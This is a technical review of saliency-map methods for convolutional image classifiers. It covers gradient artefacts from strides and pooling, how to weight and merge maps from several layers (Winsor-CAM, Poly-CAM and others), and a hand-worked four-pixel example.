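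Grabska-Barwińska had noticed the consequences in 2020. Her control test used maps made for other photographs, so only the texture of the maps could affect the result. With VGG-16's maps, she could remove about 10% of the image signal before the predicted class changed, whichever layer the map came from. With ResNet-50's maps, the amount dropped at the last layer before almost every reduction in grid size. VGG-16 reduces its grids by max-pooling, while ResNet-50 uses max-pooling only once, after its first layer, and strided convolutions after that. She suspected that the strides caused the drops, and recommended max-pooling for networks that people need to interpret.

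Muzellec, Fel and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023). They measured the amount of fine-grained variation in the gradients at each layer and found that it jumped at max-pooling layers in both VGG-16 and ResNet50V2, a later version of ResNet-50. The jumps also appeared in an untrained network, so the architecture causes them. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling greatly reduced them.

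The two findings probably differ because they concern different quantities. Max-pooling sends the gradient to one position in each window, which makes a single channel's gradient very uneven, but that position varies between channels. Grabska-Barwińska summed gradient × activation over all the channels of a layer, which evens out much of this unevenness. The unevenness from a strided convolution follows the same spatial pattern in every channel, so it can remain after summing. Strides are therefore the greater concern for merged maps of gradient × activation, while both strides and max-pooling are a problem for maps of pixel gradients.

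### Filtering the pattern out

Herdt and colleagues tried three remedies, leaving the network's first strided convolution unchanged in each case:

- They replaced each strided convolution with two ordinary convolutions and a bilinear reduction between them, and trained these to reproduce the original outputs.
- They changed only the backward pass, shifting the gradient by one cell horizontally, vertically and diagonally and averaging the three shifted copies with the original.
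- They ran each strided convolution on four shifted copies of its input and averaged the outputs.

In the one-dimensional example, averaging the gradient with a shifted copy turns 1.2 and 0.25 into 0.725 everywhere, half of what a stride of 1 would give. In the next table of results, total variation measures how much neighbouring cells differ. The last two columns show DeepLift results averaged over three ImageNet networks and their hidden layers. DeepLift compares activations with those for a baseline image.

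| Remedy | ResNet-50 accuracy (originally 76.15%) | Cut in total variation of ResNet-50's gradients | Change in insertion score | Change in deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained replacement | 76.05% | 8.2% | +2.1% | +11.8% |
| Averaged gradients | unchanged | 13.2% | +0.8% | +16.2% |
| Averaged outputs | 73.00% | 16.3% | −7.0% | +44.2% |

All three made the maps smoother but also raised the deletion score, where lower is better. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network relies on some positions more than others because of its strides. If so, the checkerboard partly reflects how the network works, and smoothing it away makes the map easier to read but less accurate. They recommend trying averaged gradients first because this needs no training.

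Muzellec and colleagues instead filter the pixel gradient with FORGrad, which uses a Fourier transform to remove fine detail above a cut-off frequency. They chose the cut-off for each network and attribution method by maximising the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,280 ImageNet images, then tested it on 1,280 others. On ResNet50, filtering raised this difference from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad, compared with 0.31 for Grad-CAM. Two other methods that average over noisy images did not improve.

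In one example from Muzellec and colleagues, the best cut-off was 10 on a scale where 224 means no filtering. That leaves about as much detail as a grid 10 to 20 cells wide, so the best pixel-gradient map was hardly finer than one from a deep layer. Part of the gain from filtering may come from the tests. As Grabska-Barwińska points out, removing scattered pixels disrupts a network's predictions wherever those pixels are, which gives any smooth map an advantage. But Muzellec and colleagues found that the filtered gradient predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the full gradient, which suggests that the fine detail it removes carries little information.

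Filtering the gradient worked better than filtering the finished attribution map. It also makes sense to filter maps from hidden layers on the layer's own grid, before taking absolute values or enlarging. If the gradients alternate between 1.2 and −0.8, averaging neighbours before taking absolute values gives 0.2, while averaging them afterwards gives 1.0.

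## Choosing, weighting and adding the layers

After resizing each layer's map to the same size, a program has to merge them. Whether merging helps can depend on which layers are included. In one test on medical images, averaging the maps from all layers gave worse outlines than using the last layer's map alone, but averaging only the maps from the last block gave better ones.

### What early and late layers contribute

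Late layers separate the classes best, but early layers have the finest grids. An early-layer cell can locate an edge to within a few pixels, but that edge may belong to an object of any class.

Rebuffi and colleagues used the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007 to look for the best single layer for each kind of map. The signed sum of gradient × activation, selective NormGrad and Grad-CAM did best at the last stage of both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. NormGrad did best one stage earlier, and the plain sum of gradients at the second stage. Only guided backpropagation on VGG-16 did best at the input.

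A pointing game score depends much more on finding the right object than on drawing its outline, so earlier layers may still help even if the last layer scores best.

### Adding and multiplying

Let $m_j$ be the map of layer $j$ and $\gamma_j$ its weight, with weights that add up to 1. The two basic rules are a weighted sum and a weighted product:

$$M_{\text{sum}} = \sum_j \gamma_j\, m_j, \qquad M_{\text{product}} = \prod_j m_j^{\gamma_j}.$$

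With equal weights, the sum is the ordinary average. A sum can be fairly high where only one layer is bright, but a product is high only where all of them are. Here is an example for the class "dog" with one late and one early layer:

| | Dog's outline | Dog's smooth flank | Cat's outline | Sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late layer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Early layer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
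| Sum, equal weights | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Product, equal weights | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Sum, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Product, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0 |

With equal weights, neither rule separates the dog's flank from the cat's outline, because both regions are bright in one layer and dark in the other. The product darkens both, which suppresses the cat but also leaves a dark area inside the dog. Giving the late layer more weight separates them under either rule.

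If any layer is zero at a position, the product there is zero. Min-max rescaling gives every map at least one zero, so the product can be zero at a position only because one layer has its minimum there. Adding a small constant to each map before multiplying prevents this. Low values above zero reduce the product less when there are many layers. If 12 of 13 equally weighted layers have a value of 1 and the other has 0.01, the weighted product is 0.70, compared with 0.92 for the weighted sum.

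The product also requires maps without negative values, since a fractional power of a negative number is not a real number. A sum can keep negative values, which represent evidence against the class.

On the other hand, rescaling a layer's map doesn't change how the product ranks positions. For example, multiplying the late layer's map by 10 multiplies the merged map by $10^{0.8}$, or about 6.3, at every position. In a sum, the same change makes the late layer count ten times as much, so the weights mean little unless the program first puts the maps on a common scale.

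### Four ways to set the weights

Rebuffi and colleagues tried four ways of weighting the layers, each with both a sum and a product:

- Feature spread measures how much a layer's activations differ between images. For each image, the program adds up each channel over all positions. The weight is the average distance of these totals from their mean over many images.
- Classification accuracy is the share of images that a linear classifier gets right when it sees only that layer's activations.
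- Linear weights grow in equal steps with depth, so layer $j$ of $J$ gets $j/J$.
- Uniform weights are the same for every layer.

They then scaled each set of weights to the same total. The table compares the pointing game hit rates, in percent, of the best single layer and the best of the eight combinations.

| Map | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
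| Gradient × activation | 90.2 → 91.2 | 81.9 → 83.8 | 86.4 → 86.9 | 74.5 → 77.4 |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4 → 88.7 | 77.0 → 79.1 | 86.0 → 86.8 | 72.6 → 74.5 |
| NormGrad | 84.6 → 83.5 | 72.2 → 70.2 | 81.9 → 81.8 | 64.8 → 64.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 → 90.5 | 82.3 → 82.6 | 86.6 → 80.6 | 74.0 → 67.8 |
| Largest absolute gradient | 83.9 → 83.3 | 70.3 → 69.4 | 86.6 → 82.7 | 66.4 → 67.4 |
| Sum of gradients | 80.0 → 77.4 | 62.9 → 59.5 | 76.8 → 77.2 | 57.9 → 59.4 |

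Merged gradient × activation scored highest in every column, ahead of far more complicated methods, and needs only one forward and one backward pass. But merging is not a general improvement. Across the nine methods tested, the best merged map beat the best single layer in 13 of 36 comparisons, and only gradient × activation and selective NormGrad improved with merging in all four columns.

Grad-CAM lost 6 points on VGG-16, which is unsurprising because its maps are poor in earlier layers. None of the weightings tested was steep enough to stop those maps from lowering the score.

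The two methods that benefited from merging improved more on the difficult images, which have smaller objects. This fits the idea that early layers add precision, since small objects are easier to miss with a coarse grid.

How the layers were weighted mattered more than whether they were added or multiplied. The next table shows the percentage-point change for gradient × activation relative to its best single layer.

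| Weights | Rule | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sum | +0.57 | +1.47 | +0.22 | +2.09 |
| Accuracy | Product | +0.87 | +1.84 | +0.42 | +2.91 |
| Feature spread | Sum | +0.81 | +1.66 | −3.01 | −7.18 |
| Feature spread | Product | +1.01 | +1.78 | −2.92 | −6.80 |
| Linear | Sum | +0.68 | +0.74 | +0.36 | +2.22 |
| Linear | Product | +0.52 | +0.72 | +0.49 | +2.87 |
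| Uniform | Sum | +0.58 | +1.29 | −0.61 | −0.20 |
| Uniform | Product | +0.32 | +0.83 | −0.25 | +0.52 |

Rebuffi and colleagues call the product the most effective rule. It outperformed the sum in 25 of the 32 comparisons for gradient × activation and selective NormGrad, but usually by less than a point.

Feature spread was the best weighting for gradient × activation on all ResNet-50 images and the worst on VGG-16. It depends on the absolute size of activations. In VGG-16's last two layers, activations differ less between images in absolute terms, so these layers get less weight, even though a linear classifier does better with them than with any earlier layer. A more basic flaw is that rescaling a layer's activations changes the spread even when the next layer's weights cancel the effect on the output.

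The published gains should be discounted somewhat, because Rebuffi and colleagues picked both the best layer and the best weights by their results on the test photographs, separately for each column. The four best figures for gradient × activation come from three different combinations. Choosing feature spread because it scored best on ResNet-50 and then using it on VGG-16 would have lost about 3 points, or 7 on difficult images. On 4,952 photographs, a hit rate near 90% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a gain of half a point could be partly due to chance.

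The evidence for linear weights is stronger. They need no training or data, and they beat the best single layer for both gradient × activation and selective NormGrad, on both networks and both sets of images, with either rule. Accuracy weights also beat it, but they require a separate classifier for each layer. The comparison slightly favors the single layer over merging, because that layer was chosen as the best one on the test images.

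### How many layers to include

Grabska-Barwińska gave each layer equal weight and asked how many to include. She started with the top layer's map of gradient × activation and added one layer at a time. Her pixel-removal test gave two measures. The first was how much of the image she could remove before the predicted class changed. The second, which shows how accurate the map is, was how much more she could remove using the image's own map than using maps made from other photographs.

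On VGG-16, adding each layer, down to the first, improved the map or made it no worse, and averaging all the layers worked best. With that average, about 15 percentage points more of the image signal could be removed than with a map from another photograph. Adding the input made the map worse on both measures, although the input is the only layer map that appears in FullGrad's decomposition.

On ResNet-50, only the top two layers were worth including. The second layer from the top was the most accurate on its own. Averaging it with the top layer gave about the same accuracy and allowed more of the image to be removed overall. Adding further layers made the maps slightly worse. The suspected cause was the patterns that strided convolutions leave in the gradients. Skip connections were another possible cause, but neither was tested.

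Keeping the signs of the maps made the problem worse. With signed maps, averaging more layers sharply reduced quality in the original ResNet-50, but reduced it much less in the version without biases.

These results seem to conflict with those of Rebuffi and colleagues, who found that even a uniform average improved the ResNet-50 maps slightly. The difference may come from which layers each averaged. The best ResNet-50 layers that Rebuffi and colleagues list are all outputs of whole stages, of which there are four. Grabska-Barwińska had 17 layers, so her two best made up only 12% of an average of all of them. She did not try weights that increase with depth, which might have let earlier layers contribute without dominating.

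Her test also uses only the predicted class, so it can't detect whether merging made the maps for different classes more alike. This is a known risk of adding maps of absolute values.

### Winsor-CAM

*Winsor-CAM* sets the weights separately for each image. Its name comes from winsorising, a way of limiting extreme values in statistics. The method has six steps:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map for every convolutional layer, including the final ReLU.
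2. Enlarge all the maps to the largest grid in the network.
3. Score each layer by averaging its Grad-CAM channel weights, or by taking the largest one, and set negative scores to zero.
4. Find the $p$-th percentile of the positive scores and lower any score above it to that value.
5. Rescale the positive scores to run from 0.1 up to at most 1, and leave zeros at zero.
6. Multiply each layer's map by its rescaled score and add them up.

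The user chooses $p$. Suppose five layers, from early to late, have average channel weights of −2, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Step 5 uses the smallest and largest positive scores from before the clipping, so the layers get these final weights:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 100$ (no clipping) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| $p = 50$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
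| $p = 0$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A lower $p$ makes the weights more equal, which typically gives early layers more influence. At $p = 0$, the map is a plain average of the layers with positive scores.

The layer score excludes a layer with channel weights of 2 and −3 because they average −0.5, even though its Grad-CAM map may be bright wherever only the first channel is active. Like feature spread, the score also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling the activations and halving the next layer's weights leaves the Grad-CAM map unchanged but halves the score. The published steps also do not rescale the maps before adding them, so a layer can have a strong influence just because its map has large values.

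The main test used the same photographs as the comparison of resizing methods. The detailed results are for DenseNet121, and the table covers correctly classified images. Distance is the gap between the centre of the map and the centre of the object, divided by the length of the image diagonal.

| Map | IoU | Distance | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winsor-CAM, best $p$ for each image | 0.468 | 0.059 | 0.656 | 0.197 |
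| Winsor-CAM, one fixed $p$ | 0.441–0.445 | 0.064–0.066 | 0.636–0.643 | 0.208–0.215 |
| FullGrad | 0.433 | 0.072 | 0.588 | 0.251 |
| Plain average of all layers | 0.428 | 0.067 | 0.648 | 0.207 |
| Last layer | 0.390 | 0.074 | 0.623 | 0.242 |

The headline IoU of 0.468 in *Winsor-CAM* can't be achieved in practice, because the evaluator made 11 maps for each image and used the object's true outline to pick the best. Anyone who has that outline doesn't need a map to find the object. Keeping the best of 11 would also raise the average IoU even if the maps differed only at random. *Winsor-CAM* presents the score as an upper bound for an expert who adjusts $p$ by hand, but does not test whether experts choose well.

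With one fixed percentile, the IoU was at most 0.445, 0.017 above that of the plain average. Most of that gain comes from leaving out layers, since the IoU was 0.442 at $p = 0$, where all the remaining layers have the same weight. Choosing the best percentile added only 0.003. On insertion and deletion, the plain average did slightly better than every fixed percentile.

The lead of the fixed settings over FullGrad was small in IoU, between 0.008 and 0.012, and larger in insertion and deletion.

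DenseNet121 is also an unusually favourable network for merging. The next table gives the IoU for all six networks.

| Network | Last layer | Plain average | Winsor-CAM, best $p$ for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.390 | 0.428 | 0.468 |
| ResNet50 | 0.354 | 0.334 | 0.386 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.374 | 0.370 | 0.404 |
| VGG16 | 0.367 | 0.348 | 0.389 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.314 | 0.308 | 0.350 |
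| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.398 | 0.280 | 0.391 |

On the other five networks, the plain average did worse than the last layer alone. DenseNet121 is probably an exception because each layer in a DenseNet adds a few channels to those it receives and passes them all on. Its last convolutional layer produces only 32 of the 1,024 channels that reach the classifier. A map of that layer alone misses most of the evidence, so adding almost any nearby layer should help.

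EfficientNet-B0 is the only network where the last layer had a higher IoU than Winsor-CAM, even when Winsor-CAM used the best percentile for each image. *Winsor-CAM* used only this network's depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately, and gives that choice and the network's design as likely causes. On the other four networks, Winsor-CAM's IoU was 0.022 to 0.036 higher than the last layer's. Using the true outline to pick the percentile $p$ raised IoU by 0.023 on DenseNet121, so a fixed percentile might lose much of the lead on other networks.

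The layer ablation on DenseNet121 shows where the improvement comes from:

| Layers included | Photographs, plain average | Photographs, best $p$ | Polyps, plain average | Polyps, best $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.390 | – | 0.313 | – |
| Last block | 0.425 | 0.450 | 0.341 | 0.365 |
| Last two blocks | 0.419 | 0.465 | 0.293 | 0.370 |
| Last three blocks | 0.424 | 0.467 | 0.273 | 0.367 |
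| All layers | 0.428 | 0.468 | 0.265 | 0.367 |

On photographs, the plain average gets nearly all of its improvement from adding the other layers in the last block to the last layer. All the layers in that block have the same coarse grid, so the improvement can't come from finer positions. This fits the explanation that the added layers supply the missing channels.

The polyp columns use PolypGen, a set of endoscopy images in which the network detects growths in the bowel. The plain average got worse with each block added to the last one. Weights mattered much more on these images. A fixed percentile gave an IoU between 0.325 and 0.348, compared with 0.265 for the plain average of all layers. But a plain average of the last block alone is much simpler and did almost as well as the best fixed percentile, with an IoU of 0.341. FullGrad had a lower IoU than every fixed percentile, at 0.309,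 but beat them all on deletion.

### Refining the map step by step

A product of a coarse and a fine layer has a drawback when early layers respond strongly to the wrong object. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, avoid this by letting each finer layer redistribute saliency only within a small area. They start with the last layer's map and work back towards the input:

$$P_L = m_L, \qquad P_l = \frac{m_l}{\mathrm{up}(\mathrm{avg}(m_l))} \odot \mathrm{up}(P_{l+1}).$$

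Here $m_l$ is the map of layer $l$ without negative values, "avg" averages it over the block of fine cells that each coarser cell covers, and "up" enlarges the result again with bilinear interpolation. The fraction compares each fine cell with the average of its block.

Suppose one coarse cell lies over a dog and has a value of 0.8, and another lies over a cat and has 0.1. Each covers four fine cells. Ignoring the smoothing from interpolation, the result is:

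| | Coarse value | Fine layer | Plain product | Poly-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.8 | 1, 3, 0, 0 | 0.8, 2.4, 0, 0 | 0.8, 2.4, 0, 0 |
| Cat | 0.1 | 10, 30, 0, 0 | 1, 3, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.3, 0, 0 |

In the plain product, the early layer's strong response to the cat outweighs the late layer's stronger response to the dog. In Poly-CAM, the block averages stay at 0.8 and 0.1, so the late layer determines how much saliency each block gets and the early layer only determines how it is distributed within the block. Englebert and colleagues report that this normalisation is critical to the method.

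Poly-CAM weights each channel by masking the image and measuring the class probability, rather than by using gradients. One version uses Score-CAM's weights, which depend on the probability when only the area that the channel highlights is visible. A second uses the drop in probability when that area is hidden, and a third combines the two. On VGG-16, Englebert and colleagues used the last layer of each block. These five layers have 1,472 channels in total, so the first two versions each need about 1,500 forward passes per image and the combined version needs about twice as many. The merging formula works with any non-negative layer map, including one based on gradients.

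The method was tested on 2,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. Zoom-CAM (2021), like LayerCAM, multiplies activations by the gradient at each position and merges several layers.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Score-CAM | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| LayerCAM, several layers | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Zoom-CAM, all layers | 0.46 | 0.37 |
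| Poly-CAM, visible area | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Poly-CAM, hidden area | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Poly-CAM, both | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Score-CAM and the first version of Poly-CAM weight channels in the same way, so comparing them isolates the effect of merging layers. Merging improved results by 0.01 on VGG-16 and 0.04 on ResNet-50. Grabska-Barwińska found the opposite pattern, with a large benefit on VGG-16 and little on ResNet-50, and suspected that strides disturbed the gradients in ResNet-50. Poly-CAM's larger gain on that network lends some support to her explanation, because Poly-CAM doesn't use gradients. The evidence is indirect, because the two studies also used different merging rules and tests.

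On VGG-16, Zoom-CAM matched the best version of Poly-CAM without using any masked images. The stronger argument for Poly-CAM is how its maps look. In the published examples, they highlight the spots of a spotted salamander and leave out a smile drawn on some oranges. This argument also calls for some caution, because the fine detail comes from early layers, whose activations follow edges and textures whether or not these matter to the class.

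### Scoring layers with altered images

*Integrative CAM* (Singh, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) weights layers using the original image and several altered copies. The method adds random noise to each copy and blacks out a random share of its pixels. It then scores each layer's importance from the gradients and activations that all these images produce. A copy counts more if it differs moderately from the original in structure but leaves the network's class probabilities nearly the same.

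The method ranks the layers by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until they account for at least 95% of the total. With scores of 50, 30, 16 and 4, it keeps the first three, because the first two reach only 80% and the third brings the total to 96%. Each kept layer's weight is its share of the kept layers' combined score, here 52%, 31% and 17%.

To make each layer's map, Singh and colleagues multiply the activations by the gradient at each position, as LayerCAM does, and by a simplified version of Grad-CAM++'s position factors. They also add a bias term, which is the part of the class score that the weighted activations don't account for. In their preferred version, this term is the same at every position of a channel. Adding a constant to a whole map doesn't change the ranking of its positions, and min-max rescaling removes the constant. The term can therefore affect the picture only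 if a ReLU or another cut-off is applied after it.

The evidence comparing Integrative CAM directly with other methods comes from a small survey. Ten people looked at maps for 50 ImageNet photographs and picked the one that best represented the object. Integrative CAM got 48.8% of the score, LayerCAM 22.7%, Grad-CAM++ 15.5% and Grad-CAM 12.9%. The photographs were the ones that ResNet-50 classified most confidently, from five of its most reliable classes. People judged how well a map fitted the object, which doesn't show whether the network used the highlighted area. The survey also compared complete methods, so it doesn't show how much the layer selection contributed.

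### Related ways of merging

Some recent methods merge other things than plain layer maps. Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, merge the maps of two methods, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. They set the lowest 10% of the Grad-CAM map to zero and add the two maps, weighted by the class score when each map serves as a mask on the image. They then merge the result, $L_1$, with the Score-CAM map, $L_2$, by a rule that depends on how well the two agree at each position:

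$$M = S \max(L_1, L_2) + (1 - S)\,\frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}, \qquad S = 1 - |L_1 - L_2|.$$

Values of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.895, close to the maximum, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.58, closer to the average of 0.5. The rule could merge two layers just as well, and a low value in one layer would reduce the result less than it would with a product, which would give 0.3 in the second case.

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the average drop was 26.3 for Grad-CAM, 20.1 for Score-CAM, 18.0 for a simple sum of the two and 13.3 for the full method. Some of the improvement may come from brightness, because the formula never gives less than the average of the two maps, and a brighter map tends to have a lower average drop whichever regions it highlights. Dekdegue and colleagues also report that the full method takes 4.2 seconds per image, nearly all of it spent on Score-CAM, compared with 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM.

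*Winsor-CAM* describes two more multi-layer methods from 2025. HiResRP-CAM starts from a class activation map and passes relevance back through the layers to get a finer map. EigenLayer-CAM breaks each layer's activations down into their main patterns and scales them by positive gradients.

### Picking layers in a new network

No published set of layers or weights has worked best on every network, so a small test is worthwhile before choosing one. The following procedure needs a few hundred images with marked objects, including some images that contain two classes.

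1. Split the images into two halves, one for choosing and one for reporting.
2. List the candidate layers. The last activation before each reduction in grid size is a good start, together with the last one before the classifier. In networks that join channels from several layers, such as DenseNet and Inception, take the joined output of a block instead of its last convolution.
3. Compute gradient × activation with its signs at each candidate, or LayerCAM if the map only has to locate objects. Leave out Grad-CAM except at the last layer.
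4. Divide each map by its largest absolute value, so that the weights have a clear meaning.
5. Score each layer alone on the first half of the images, with the measure that matters for the application, and also check that the maps for two classes in the same image differ. The best layer is the one that a merged map has to beat.
6. Start with the last layer and add one earlier layer at a time, using linear weights. Stop when the score no longer improves or the maps for different classes become more alike.
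7. For the layers that remain, compare a sum with a product. For the product, set negative values to zero first and add a small constant.
8. Run the chosen merged map and the best single layer once on the second half of the images, and report both scores.

If the merged map outscores the single-layer map by less than the scores vary between random samples of images, the single layer is the better choice because it has fewer settings to explain.

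## One small network worked through under different settings

This example uses an invented network with four input pixels, which is small enough to work through by hand. Its saliency map is brightest at pixel 1, pixel 2 or pixel 4, depending on the settings. The weights were chosen to produce these differences, so the example shows what each operation does but not how often real networks behave this way.

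### From four pixels to a score

The input is a strip of four pixels, $x = (3, 0, 1, 4)$. Layer 1 has two filters, each one pixel wide:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x + 2).$$

Filter $a$ responds to pixels brighter than 2 and filter $b$ to pixels darker than 2. The network then adds neighbouring pairs, which turns each channel's four values into two cells. Cell 1 covers pixels 1 and 2, and cell 2 covers pixels 3 and 4. With $A$ and $B$ for the paired sums of $a$ and $b$, layer 2 computes

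$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(2A - B + 1), \qquad d = \mathrm{ReLU}(-A + 2B - 1),$$

and the class score is $f = \sum c - \sum d$.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| $B$ | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| $c$ | 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 | 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 |
| $d$ | −1 + 4 − 1 = 2 | −2 + 2 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU sets to 0 |

The score is (1 + 4) − (2 + 0) = 3.

In the backward pass, the gradient is 1 at both cells of $c$ and −1 at both cells of $d$. The ReLU blocks the gradient at cell 2 of $d$, where the filter's output was negative. Cell 1 therefore passes back 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3 to $A$ and (−1) × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −3 to $B$. Cell 2 passes back 2 to $A$ and −1 to $B$. Because the pixels were added in pairs, both pixels in a pair receive the same gradient.

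| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Activation of $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Activation of $b$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient at $a$ | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient at $b$ | −3 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient × activation, both channels | 3 | −6 | −1 | 4 |

### Checking the sum

Checking completeness requires the gradients at the filters' outputs, before each ReLU. These are (3, 0, 0, 2) for $a$, (0, −3, −1, 0) for $b$, (1, 1) for $c$ and (−1, 0) for $d$. They give a gradient of (3, 3, 1, 2) at the input.

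| Part of the score | Value at each position | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 9, 0, 1, 8 | 18 |
| Bias of $a$ (−2) | −6, 0, 0, −4 | −10 |
| Bias of $b$ (2) | 0, −6, −2, 0 | −8 |
| Bias of $c$ (1) | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Bias of $d$ (−1) | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 3 |

The input contributes 18, the layer-1 biases −18 and the layer-2 biases 3, for a total of 3. If a program used the gradients taken after the ReLUs for the bias terms, the total would be −14, so checking the total would reveal the mistake.

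Gradient × activation at layer 1 adds up to 0, and the layer-2 biases supply the whole score of 3. Biases also explain why pixel 2 has a value of 0 at the input and −6 at layer 1. The pixel is black, so its gradient times its value is 0 at the input. Filter $b$ has a weight of −1 and can respond to a black pixel only because of its bias. Grabska-Barwińska suspected that such filters cause large areas to change sign in ResNet-50's maps. A filter with a negative weight can carry the same information as one with a positive weight if it has a large enough bias, but not without a bias.

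### The settings side by side

All of these maps explain the same score for the same four pixels:

| Setting | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Brightest | Operation behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, signed sum | 3 | −6 | −1 | 4 | 4 | Starting point |
| Layer 1, ReLU after the sum | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | ReLU hides pixels 2 and 3 |
| Layer 1, absolute value after the sum | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Absolute value turns −6 into 6 |
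| Layer 1, Grad-CAM | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | Averaging the gradients dims pixel 1 relative to pixel 4 |
| Layer 2, signed sum, resized | −1 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 4 | 4 | Interpolation makes pixel 2 positive |
| Layer 2, absolute value, then resized | 1 | 1.75 | 3.25 | 4 | 4 | Absolute value brightens pixels 1 to 3 |
| FullGrad | 3 | 1.75 | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1 | Absolute values stop the input and bias terms from cancelling |
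| Absolute layer totals, rescaled and added | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 4 | Adding layer 2 lifts pixel 4 above pixel 2 |

At layer 1, taking absolute values before or after summing the channels gives the same result, because only one filter is active at each pixel. At layer 2, both filters are active in cell 1, where their products are 1 and −2. Cell 1 therefore gets 0 with a ReLU after the sum, 1 with an absolute value after the sum, and 3 with absolute values before it. Cell 2 gets 4 in all three cases.

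A second class with the opposite weights, $\sum d - \sum c$, would have a score of −3. Every gradient would change sign, so the layer-1 map with a ReLU would become (0, 6, 1, 0), and its brightest pixel would be pixel 2 instead of pixel 4. Both single-layer maps that use absolute values would stay the same, as would FullGrad and the absolute layer totals.

### Where Grad-CAM agrees and where it doesn't

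At layer 1, Grad-CAM averages the gradients of $a$ to 2.5 and those of $b$ to −2. Multiplying these weights by the activations gives (2.5, −4, −2, 5), and the final ReLU leaves (2.5, 0, 0, 5). Pixel 1 is now half as bright as pixel 4, compared with three quarters as bright under gradient × activation. The ratio falls because averaging lowers the gradient of $a$ at pixel 1 from 3 to 2.5 and raises it at pixel 4 from 2 to 2.5.

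At layer 2, each channel has the same gradient in both cells, so averaging the gradients over the cells doesn't change them. Grad-CAM and gradient × activation therefore both give (−1, 4) before the ReLU. The proof by Draelos and Carin also applies here because only one linear layer follows. Cell 1 lowered the score by 1 and cell 2 raised it by 4.

*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) shows similar agreement in a real classifier that detects malicious programs using images made from their code. At the last convolutional layer, the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps were almost identical for two sample programs. The paper describes the differences as negligible and predicts larger ones at intermediate layers, as happens in the small network.

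The agreement at layer 2 also depends on whether the program records values before or after the ReLU. Before the ReLU, $d$ has values of 2 and −1 and gradients of −1 and 0. Grad-CAM's weight for $d$ is then −0.5 instead of −1, and its map is (0, 4.5). Gradient × value is still (−1, 4), because the ReLU sets the gradient to zero wherever its input is negative. For a standard ResNet-50, pytorch-grad-cam's *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision* suggests the whole last block as the layer, and that block's output comes after the ReLU. Selecting the last convolution inside the block would instead give values from before the ReLU.

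### Two cells stretched over four pixels

In bilinear mode with its other settings at their defaults, PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.interpolate* aligns the outer edges of the two grids. The centres of pixels 2 and 3 then lie a quarter and three quarters of the way from the first cell centre to the second. Pixel 2 gets 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 4 = 0.25, and pixel 3 gets 2.75. Pixels 1 and 4 lie beyond the cell centres, so they take the nearest cell's value.

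| Resizing of (−1, 4) | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | −1 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Bilinear, aligned corners | −1 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 4 |
| Nearest neighbour | −1 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Bicubic | −1.53 | 0.13 | 2.87 | 4.53 |

Nearest neighbour is the function's default, so a program that doesn't name a method gets two flat blocks. The documentation's suggested fix for bicubic overshoot is to limit the result to the valid range. Without that step, bicubic resizing after the ReLU turns (0, 4) into (−0.42, 0.91, 3.09, 4.42).

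With bilinear resizing, pixel 2 looks like weak evidence for the class, although it has the strongest evidence against the class at layer 1. Its positive value comes entirely from cell 2, which doesn't cover that pixel.

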